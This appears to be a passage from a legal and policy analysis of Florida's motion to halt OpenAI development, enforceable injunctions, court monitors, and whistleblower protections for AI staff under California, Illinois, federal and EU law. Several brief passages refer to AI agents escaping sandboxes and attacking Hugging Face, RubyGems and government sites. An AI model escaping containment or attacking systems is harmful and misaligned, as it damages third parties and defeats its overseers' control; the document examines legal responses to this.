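The motion also targets the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order on model development would apply to Sam Altman as well as the company. If he ignored it, the state could ask the judge to hold him in contempt without first proving that an order against OpenAI also bound him.

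Florida relies on public nuisance to seek the ban on development. The motion calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. As evidence, the motion cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. It also cites news reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026).

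Florida also uses the industry's own warnings. Slashdot reports that the state's motion quotes Paul Christiano, who said on joining OpenAI's board that there was "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The motion also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees that called for enforced slowdowns if necessary. Florida writes of OpenAI and Altman, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." These statements are useful evidence that the danger is real, but a company can support a rule for the whole industry without agreeing that a court should stop only that company. OpenAI's spokesperson argued roughly this to Walker and Lotz, calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

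By the time Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards and made "alignment improvements". OpenAI can argue that this makes an order unnecessary. But it can end a voluntary pause whenever it decides the safeguards are good enough, while it would need a judge's permission to end a court order. The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that a short, similar order would seriously harm it.

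The most difficult objection for Florida to answer may be that the ban on development goes beyond its complaint. The June complaint is about the marketing and design of ChatGPT, while the ban is about models that OpenAI has not yet released. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary order should be of the same kind as the relief a plaintiff could win at the end of the case. That decision does not bind Florida's courts on their own procedure, but a judge there may well find it persuasive. Florida could reduce the problem by amending its complaint to cover the escaped agents.

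The request also shows that even an urgent remedy can take months. OpenAI transferred the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law. On July 10 the state asked for the case to be sent back to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sent it back in September because it lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Uthmeier filed his motion almost four months after the original complaint. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation and records no ruling.

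Uthmeier lost a similar motion in August 2025, when a federal judge refused to order Snapchat to keep children off its service because the state law behind the request was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The OpenAI motion relies on different laws, but a state must still show that it is likely to win, even when it faces an easier test for harm.

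### Writing an order that a court can enforce

"Third-party approved safety guardrails" is too vague for a court order. It leaves open who the third party is, what standard they apply, and whether OpenAI may choose and pay them. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document.

In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down a Commission order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security programme. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce, because it did not specify what the company had to do and would have left a judge to work out the details in contempt hearings. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models "safely" would have the same defect.

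A more enforceable order might forbid OpenAI from running agents with their safeguards removed on any system connected to the internet, and require it to stop all such runs within an hour of discovering an escape. A judge can decide whether a company obeyed those terms without knowing much about machine learning. But precise terms go out of date. Agents may find a way out that the order does not mention, or a better kind of sandbox may need a connection that the order forbids. Either side can ask the judge to change an injunction when the facts change, but that takes time.

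California law lets judges appoint a neutral expert to investigate technical questions and testify. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers or depend on them for access, so finding a neutral one may be difficult. But much of the dispute is about ordinary facts that don't require this expertise, such as whether anyone was watching the alerts.

### Monitors

A court-appointed monitor checks whether a company is obeying an order and reports to the judge, who decides what to do about any violation. The best precedent in technology is the antitrust settlement between Microsoft, the federal government and several states, which a judge approved in 2002. The settlement created a committee of three software experts, one chosen by the plaintiffs, one by Microsoft and the third by the other two. The members could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff,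 at the company's expense. The arrangement was due to last five years, but the court extended it until 2011.

A similar committee at OpenAI could inspect test environments, read monitoring logs and question researchers. Its powers would come from the court, so OpenAI could not limit it to 18 days of records or rule out questions about safeguards, as it did with METR's investigation. The Microsoft settlement barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings. A state should avoid copying that term, because it meant the plaintiffs had to prove any violation again from other sources.

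A monitor who spends years inside a company may come to see problems as its staff do, and one with access to model weights and unreleased research is another target for spies. A state could limit both risks by appointing monitors for short terms and having them work on the company's premises.

### Conduct outside the state

The five OpenAI entities that Florida sued all have their principal place of business in San Francisco, and Altman lives in California. A Florida judge with authority over a defendant can order it to act outside the state, but a ban on development would control work that happens almost entirely outside Florida. The Constitution limits that kind of control. Florida also could not count on a California court to enforce a temporary injunction, because states must generally respect one another's final judgments, and a temporary injunction is not final.

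Florida's requests about children and advertising are easier to enforce, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT for users in Florida alone. California is better placed to regulate testing, since the defendants' headquarters and many likely witnesses are within reach of its courts. But a California order would have to bind OpenAI wherever it rents computers, or the company could move its riskiest tests to another state.

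### The cost of a mistaken order

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction may find out at trial that the company did nothing wrong. If an order idled 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, it would waste $4.8 million a day, or $144 million in 30 days. This is an upper estimate of the waste from idle chips, because the company could use most of them for something else. It leaves out the harm to customers who have to wait for a better model, and any business that moves to a less careful competitor.

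A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, but the state does not. An attorney general can therefore ask for a very costly order at little financial risk to the state, so judges have good reason to prefer narrow orders. A ban on all new models could stop OpenAI from training a safer one, whereas a ban on unmonitored tests would let it resume testing as soon as it had monitoring in place.

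### The test in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in 2026 that would make it much harder to block a model. Under the draft, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under *IT Corp.*, by contrast, a state must show that it will probably prove a violation of the law, and can then rely on a presumption about harm.

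Blocking a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government might use that power against a company it dislikes or a model whose answers it finds embarrassing. The stricter test would make such abuse harder by requiring evidence of a catastrophe.

But the legal test works worst for the models that developers understand least. If a company skips its biological-weapons tests, the government may have no evidence that the model is dangerous. A judge applying the draft bill would then have to allow the release, while one applying *IT Corp.* could stop it because the company broke its framework.

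Requiring a danger to be "imminent" is a problem even when the evidence is good. Suppose a four-week delay would cost a developer and its customers $40 million, but would give the developer time to fix a flaw that could lead to a $1 billion disaster. Under Learned Hand's formula, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 4%. For a $50 billion disaster, the threshold is 0.08%. Few judges would call such an unlikely disaster imminent, particularly if it might take a year to happen.

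Congress could set a different legal standard for short delays than for long ones. A court could block a model for a few weeks if the developer had skipped a required test, and end the order once the developer ran the test and showed the government the results. The government would have to prove a catastrophic risk only if it wanted to block the model for longer.

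## Whistleblower protection: who is covered, for what, and to whom they may report

A judge can block a release over a skipped safety test only if someone reveals that the developer skipped it, and often only its employees know. US whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report something illegal, but much of the most dangerous work in AI is legal. Before SB 53, no California statute specifically prohibited companies from releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so a company could usually fire an employee for warning the state about one.

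### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said former employees would keep their equity, and it released most of them from these agreements.

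A confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

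- drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- let employees raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

SB 53 and SB 315 enact part of the second request and very little of the others. A frontier developer in California may no longer use a contract to stop its risk staff from warning the Attorney General. But SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so a promise not to criticise a lawful danger in public may still be valid. A separate California law on severance agreements protects people who discuss workplace conduct that they reasonably believe is unlawful, so it does not cover lawful dangers either.

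Employees continue to allege retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and her co-authors. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued in a California court, claiming he was targeted for trying to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026). In October three more fired OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The public evidence does not establish who is right in any of these disputes.

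### The rules side by side

California's general whistleblower rule, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies to almost every employer in the state (Smith, 2026). SB 53 added section 1107.1 for frontier developers. Illinois also has two sets of protections, because SB 315 contains its own whistleblower section and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act.

| | SB 1047, section 22607 (vetoed) | SB 53, Labor Code section 1107.1 | Illinois: SB 315 and the Whistleblower Act | California's general rule, section 1102.5 |
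|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | All employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Covered employees | SB 315: covered employees. General act: all employees | All employees |
| **Belief required** | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | SB 315: reasonable cause. General act: good faith | Reasonable cause |
| **What they may report** | A breach of the developer's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | SB 315: as in SB 53. General act: any illegality, or any substantial and specific danger to health or safety | A violation of law |
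| **Who may receive the report** | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee with power to act | SB 315: as in SB 53, plus the emergency management agency. General act: any government agency, or the company's managers, officers and directors | Any government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
| **Banned terms** | Employment terms that prevent such reports | Policies and contracts that prevent such reports, and contracts that prevent reports under section 1102.5 | SB 315: as in SB 53, but for reports under the Whistleblower Act | Rules and policies that prevent such reports |

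### From the whole workforce to the risk staff

SB 1047 would also have bound a developer's contractors and subcontractors, so a testing firm hired by the developer could not have punished its own employee for telling the state about the developer's model.

SB 53 also originally protected all employees. Legislators narrowed "employee" to "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the bill's history as reproduced by GovBuddy. The same amendment extended the ban on retaliation from large developers to all frontier developers. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue therefore must not retaliate against its covered employees, even though the state cannot seek SB 53's civil penalty from it.

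It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could include only the team that handles catastrophic risk. Employees therefore have to decide whether to report without knowing which reading a court will adopt.

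Gluck describes SB 53 as protecting contractors, but the statute mentions only employees. This matters because developers often hire contractors to attack a model in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming") and to run safety evaluations. Some of these contractors may still count as employees, because California presumes that a person paid for work is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. The presumption would not help someone employed by a separate evaluation company.

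The narrow definition matters much less in Illinois because the state's general act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, already protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to a government agency, whether or not the danger is illegal and however few people it threatens. Illinois therefore belongs with New York, which Sayidali and her co-authors single out as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. California, where OpenAI and many other AI companies have their headquarters, gives an ordinary engineer who reports a lawful danger less protection than either state.

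### Which dangers count

To use SB 53's danger clause, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents or a huge cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out. The words "health or safety" may create another gap. An autonomous cyberattack that stole $2 billion without hurting anyone would meet the financial threshold, but a company could argue that it did not endanger anyone's health or safety.

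The clause is broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* refers to a frontier developer's "foundation model", not only its frontier models, so a covered employee can report a danger from a small distilled model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Illinois's version is limited to frontier models.

Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, with no minimum level of harm. A violation of SB 53 is a violation of state law, so section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports one, not just the risk staff. Sayidali and her co-authors overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. LawAI considers this protection the act's major success. For the first time, the law protects an employee who tells the state that a company's published safety claims are false.

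Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed the weakness in the company's sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face. The danger clause would have protected a warning to the Attorney General only if the employee was on the risk staff and had good reason to fear a catastrophe. If OpenAI had promised continuous monitoring in its framework but was not doing it, any employee could have reported the breach.

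When a developer replaces a firm promise in its framework with a vague one, its employees have fewer violations they can safely report.

### Which officials may receive a warning

SB 53 removed the Labor Commissioner from the list of recipients, which is probably a small loss because that office has no particular expertise in AI. The act added federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. SB 1047's text expressly banned retaliation only for reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, so an employee who told a manager about a danger that broke no law, as most people would do first, would have had a weaker claim.

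SB 53's list of those to whom employees may report does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. An employee can still report a violation of the act to that office under the general rule, but not a danger that breaks no law. Employees can also tell the Attorney General, who does not receive the incident reports, when a company has failed to file one.

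It is less clear what officials can do with a warning about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General might be able to act through a public nuisance claim. The term "federal authority" is also undefined, and may not include members of Congress.

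New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors. They may report a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or a public body. They usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

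### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 and SB 315 require every large frontier developer to give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations to the company anonymously. Under the California text published by FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

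The quarterly duty does not require the company to show a report to an officer or director accused in it, but the clause does not forbid the company from doing so.

The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. If an employee files a report on January 5, the first update might arrive in early February. The directors might not see the report until the end of March, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

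The company has to be able to reply to anonymous reporters without learning who they are, so it needs something like an anonymous online inbox. Even then, LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, particularly if only a small team is allowed to use the channel. The act does not expressly forbid them from trying. LawAI also warns that employees may distrust a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

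An employee may use the reporting channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who honestly misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company fires them.

SB 1047's channel would have been broader. It would have been open to contractors' employees working on the covered models, and to reports of a breach of any law or a failure to tell employees about known risks. Developers would have had to keep the reports for seven years. SB 53's whistleblower section sets no such period, so a company may have discarded an old warning by the time an investigator asks for it.

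### An engineer learns of a skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but releases the model without doing the test. An engineer who builds data systems at the company, and has no responsibility for safety, discovers this.

In California the engineer is probably not a covered employee, so section 1107.1 does not apply, but section 1102.5 does because breaking the framework violates SB 53. The engineer may tell the Attorney General, any other government agency or a manager. But SB 53 does not entitle the engineer to use the anonymous channel or receive the notice of rights that covered employees must get. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises SB 53 for recognising that employees need to learn about their rights, but without the notice the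 engineer may never hear of them.

If the framework had not promised the test, skipping it would probably have been legal, and the engineer would have had no clear protection in California. SB 1047 would still have protected the engineer for reporting to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

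The table shows an engineer's legal position in each state, assuming that the framework (or SB 1047's safety protocol) promised the test and that the engineer reasonably believes the model is dangerous.

| Law | Report to the attorney general | Report to a manager | Story in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California now | Yes | Yes | No |
| California under SB 1047 | Yes | Yes, under the general rule | No |
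| Illinois in 2027 | Yes, because of the danger | Yes, because of the danger | Probably not |
| Illinois from 2028 | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| New York from 2027 | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Yes | No |

Until the duty to follow a framework takes effect in Illinois in 2028, the engineer there would rely on the general act's protection for reports of danger.

Going to the press is much riskier. Neither California section lists journalists or the public as recipients, even when the danger is imminent. The company could fire the engineer for it, and could sue if the engineer had broken a valid confidentiality agreement. Federal labour law sometimes protects employees who speak publicly about their working conditions, but it is unlikely to cover speaking about a skipped model test.

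Illinois may protect reports to a wider range of recipients. SB 315 added a clause to the state's Whistleblower Act that bans retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI act. METR observes that the clause names no recipient, so it may protect disclosure to the press or the public. The clauses covering most other reports do name recipients, which supports METR's reading by suggesting that legislators deliberately omitted one here. A company would reply that legislators would have said so clearly if they had meant to let employees publish confidential information.

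An engineer who reports to the Attorney General and then goes to the press is still protected for the first report. But the press story gives the company a separate reason to dismiss the engineer, and a court would then have to decide which report caused the dismissal. METR recommends consulting a lawyer before making even an internal report, and lists organisations that help whistleblowers find one.

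### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees and independent contractors across the country, including former ones. It has no compute or revenue threshold. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
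- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Whistleblowers would need a reasonable belief, and could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

The "substantial and specific danger" test comes from the whistleblower law for federal employees. According to Sayidali et al., courts have not required a threatened catastrophe for a report to be protected under that law. But the bill covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. A company could argue that an employee who found a flaw and reported it to Congress the same day had not given it time to respond. Legislators could remove this argument by protecting reports of the danger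 itself.

The engineer in the example could rely on the bill if the company knew that the model might be dangerous and released it untested. The bill's other main ground is a violation of federal law, so a breach of California's SB 53 would not be enough on its own.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill. The committee had not acted more than a year later, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.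 Neither had become law when Sayidali and her co-authors reviewed them in August.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers, former workers and job applicants, and any of their relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, so the directive can cover some dangers that ordinary American law misses.

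The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They may do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation. This protection is close to the last request in the "right to warn" letter, and no American law discussed here clearly provides it.

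The European AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but METR says the directive's enforceable protections are for people whose employment contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 would not protect that employee either, because it lists federal authorities but not foreign ones. California's general rule covers reports to a "government agency", but it is doubtful whether that includes a foreign one.

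Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed not to retaliate against workers who give information about systemic risks to the competent authorities. They must also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. These commitments could help American employees, who might nevertheless be unable to enforce them in an American court.

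### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

A report about a skipped test may reveal how a model works or when the company plans to release it. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only disclosures made to officials or to people inside the company. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. SB 315 has a similar exemption, but it applies to employee reports "made under Section 30", while the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but a cautious employee might not rely on that.

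The rules on trade secrets favour risk staff over other employees. California's general rule does not stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets, but section 1107.1 contains no such exception. Federal law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law, so an employee making one is safer describing the problem than handing over code.

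Some reports, such as detailed results from a biological-weapons test, could be dangerous if they reached the wrong people. This is a good reason to treat a disclosure to an official differently from one to a newspaper, and a reason for states to build secure reporting systems. LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality or anonymity requirements for reports to the Attorney General. SB 1047 would have let officials publish a complaint if that served the public interest, but only after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

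The best argument for protecting only risk staff is that they understand the evidence, so their warnings are more likely to be right. An engineer elsewhere in the company may think a test was skipped when a different team ran it under another name. But risk staff may have skipped a test themselves, or may have the most to lose by angering the executives who decide on releases.

False alarms would also be a fairly small burden. If an investigator needs a week to check each one, 100 would take one person about two years. A report alone does not block a release, because the state must still persuade a judge. Employees who expect to lose their jobs might file weak reports to gain protection, but requiring reasonable cause discourages this. A company can also still dismiss someone for an unrelated reason if it can prove that reason. California could therefore extend SB 53's danger clause to all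 employees and keep the requirement of reasonable cause.

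## How a labour commissioner handles a retaliation complaint

If a company illegally fires an employee in California for reporting a skipped safety test, the employee can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue the company. A complaint to the Commissioner is free and does not require a lawyer, and a private arbitration agreement cannot block it. However, the process is slow, and the penalties are small compared with an AI engineer's pay.

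Suppose a researcher on the risk staff of a large frontier developer tells the Attorney General on March 1 that the company skipped a biological-weapons test promised in its framework. On May 15 the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

### From complaint to court

Under *Section 98.7* of the California Labor Code (2024), the researcher has one year from her dismissal to file a complaint, and the California Labor Commissioner's Office can extend the deadline for good cause. Before 2021 she would have had six months. Staff first interview her to check that her complaint has the four elements listed in the office's *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report*: she did something the law protects, her employer knew about it, her employer punished her, and what she did helped cause the punishment.

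If the complaint passes this screening, an investigator interviews both sides and any witnesses, and reviews documents. The office can subpoena records. It keeps witnesses' names confidential unless it needs to reveal them to continue the investigation or enforce its decision.

The office must decide within a year of the filing. If it finds retaliation, it can respond in two ways:

- A *determination* directs the company to remedy the violation, for example by reinstating the researcher and paying her lost wages. If the company does not comply within 30 days, the office must sue it "promptly", and at the latest within three years.
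- A *citation* states what the company owes. The company can contest it at a hearing within the office and then ask a court to review the result. If it neither pays nor contests the citation, the citation becomes a final judgment.

A company cannot appeal a determination within the agency, but it can refuse to comply, and the office must then prove its case in court. If the office takes all the time the law allows, the researcher could wait more than four years after filing her complaint before that lawsuit begins. She can ask a judge to order the office to sue sooner, and can recover her legal fees if she wins.

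If the labour commissioner's office rejects a whistleblower's complaint, she can still sue the company, and the time the office spent on the complaint does not count against her deadline for suing. She can also sue without filing a complaint first. If she sues while her complaint is open, the office may close its investigation.

An employee who sues may be sent to private arbitration if her contract has an arbitration clause, because federal law usually requires courts to enforce such clauses. The Commissioner's office is not a party to that contract, and in *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* (2021) a California appeal court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop the office from investigating her complaint, issuing a determination or suing to enforce it. A complaint to the office may therefore be her only way to have a public court decide the dispute.

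### Whether the office hears complaints from AI staff

SB 53 omits the Labor Commissioner from its list of who can receive employees' reports of danger, but that list does not determine where an employee can complain about being fired for making a report.

The researcher reported a broken framework, so she has protection under both SB 53 and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower rule. The labour commissioner's office enforces section 1102.5, so it can hear her complaint. It could also hear the same complaint from an engineer outside the risk staff.

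The California Labor Commissioner's Office has a less clear role when risk staff warn about a danger that breaks no law, since only SB 53's own section 1107.1 protects them. The office's June 2026 list, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, does not include that section. But the section's text, as published by FindLaw, refers to an "administrative proceeding brought pursuant to this section" and to the review of citations, which would make little sense if the office had no role. Section 95 of the Labor Code also lets the office enforce any part of the code not specifically assigned to another body.

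A company could reply that legislators took much of this wording, including the references to citations, from an older whistleblower statute. The office probably has jurisdiction, but an employee in this position would be safer preparing to sue as well. California generally allows three years to file a claim based on a statute, though a claim for a penalty may have to be filed within one. Relying on the office's investigation to pause either deadline would be risky, because a court might later decide that the office had no authority to investigate.

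### Who has to prove what

The company says it dismissed the researcher for poor performance. The California Supreme Court dealt with the same defence in a case between Wallen Lawson and his employer, PPG. Lawson reported that his supervisor was having workers deliberately mis-tint unpopular paint colours so that PPG could avoid buying them back, according to Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

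The California Supreme Court rejected that test. As Justice Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets out two steps:

1. The employee shows that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

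The researcher can therefore win even if her manager really was unhappy with her work, as long as her report also contributed to the decision. She might prove this with good reviews from before March, messages about her report, or evidence that the company kept colleagues who performed worse.

"Clear and convincing" means that a fact is highly probable. California gives no percentage, but suppose a judge requires a probability of at least 75%. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway, the company loses, though it would have won under the ordinary civil standard.

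A developer's best independent reason for a dismissal may be a breach of its security rules, since an employee who reports a skipped test may have copied files to prove it. OpenAI accused the three employees it fired in October of this kind of breach. To satisfy the second step, a company would need strong evidence that it would also have dismissed someone who copied the same files and reported nothing.

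SB 53 contains the same two steps, but its clause on the burden of proof mentions only a "civil action". If the Labor Commissioner hears a complaint from an employee who warned about conduct that broke no law, the company could argue that the stricter standard does not apply in that proceeding. Section 1102.6 covers both civil actions and administrative proceedings.

### Dismissal within 90 days of a report

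The company dismissed the researcher 75 days after her report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) explains that the employee then has to show only that the employer knew about the act and punished her. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason, and the employee then has to prove in the usual way that she was punished because of the act.

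The presumption therefore helps most when a company stalls or gives no evidence. A developer with a file of critical performance reviews could rebut the presumption fairly easily. But if the researcher then proved that her report contributed to the developer's action against her, the developer would still face the higher standard under section 1102.6.

Legislators put the presumption in section 98.6, which protects employees who use their rights under the Labor Code, and in the state's equal-pay law, but not in section 1102.5. According to the committee's analysis, section 1102.5 already had its own 90-day presumption, but the text of that section contains none.

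Section 98.6 covers conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code, which contains the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2026), so the researcher can claim the presumption for reporting a violation. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its whistleblower rules in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not mention. An employee who warned about a danger that broke no law would have to rely on section 98.6's broader protection for exercising "any rights". The committee reads that phrase as covering rights under the Labor Code, which would include SB 53's whistleblower section, but a company could object that legislators had named the chapters they wanted to cover.

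The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption because judges already consider timing, and because 90 days can be too long to suggest a motive, particularly if the employee received a pay rise in between. A company that waits until day 91 avoids the presumption, but a judge can still treat the timing as evidence.

### What the researcher can recover

| Remedy | From the Labor Commissioner | In the employee's own lawsuit |
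|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Yes, but a court may have to enforce it | Yes |
| Lost wages with interest | Yes | Yes |
| Unvested shares | Possibly | Possibly |
| Penalty of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5(f) | Yes | Probably |
| Legal fees | Only for a hearing the office holds | Yes, if the court agrees |
| Damages for distress, and punitive damages | No | Yes, in suitable cases |

Since SB 497, the penalty under section 1102.5 has gone to the employee instead of the state. SB 53's whistleblower section sets no penalty for retaliation. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover the section 1102.5 penalty in some retaliation cases.

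For an AI researcher, the shares can matter much more than the penalty. Suppose this one earned $400,000 a year and held $3 million in shares that would have become hers (vested) in equal parts over three years. She immediately finds another job with the same salary but no shares. Her lost wages are zero, because courts subtract what an employee earns elsewhere. She loses the $3 million in shares, and the maximum penalty is about 0.3% of that.

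Whether she would get the shares is uncertain. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his shares vested had not earned them as wages. The researcher would answer that she did not choose to leave and that the company stopped her shares from vesting. If the Labor Commissioner takes the case to court, section 98.7 lets the judge award "any other compensation or equitable relief" that is appropriate, which is broad enough to include shares. The section also lets the Labor Commissioner's office direct a company to take any action needed to remedy a violation.

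She should ask for the shares themselves or for reinstatement on her old vesting schedule. If the company's value doubled during the case, her shares would be worth $6 million, and a cash award based on their price at her dismissal would cover only half of that.

The company also has a financial incentive to dismiss her, because it gets back $3 million in shares. If it thinks she has a one-in-four chance of recovering them, its expected loss is $750,000, plus the penalty and legal costs. It also loses her work, but it may not mind if it wants her gone. Punitive damages could weaken that incentive, though she would have to show malice, oppression or fraud to get them.

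### Returning to work before the case ends

An early court order could prevent much of this loss. The California Legislature (2017) added sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 to the Labor Code, which let an employee ask a judge for temporary relief in a whistleblower case. SB 53 gives covered employees a similar right.

The researcher has to show "reasonable cause" to believe a violation occurred, which is much easier than proving her whole case. The judge must also consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from using their rights. The order can last until the office or a court decides the case. It stays in force during an appeal, whereas most orders to take a new step, such as rehiring someone, are suspended.

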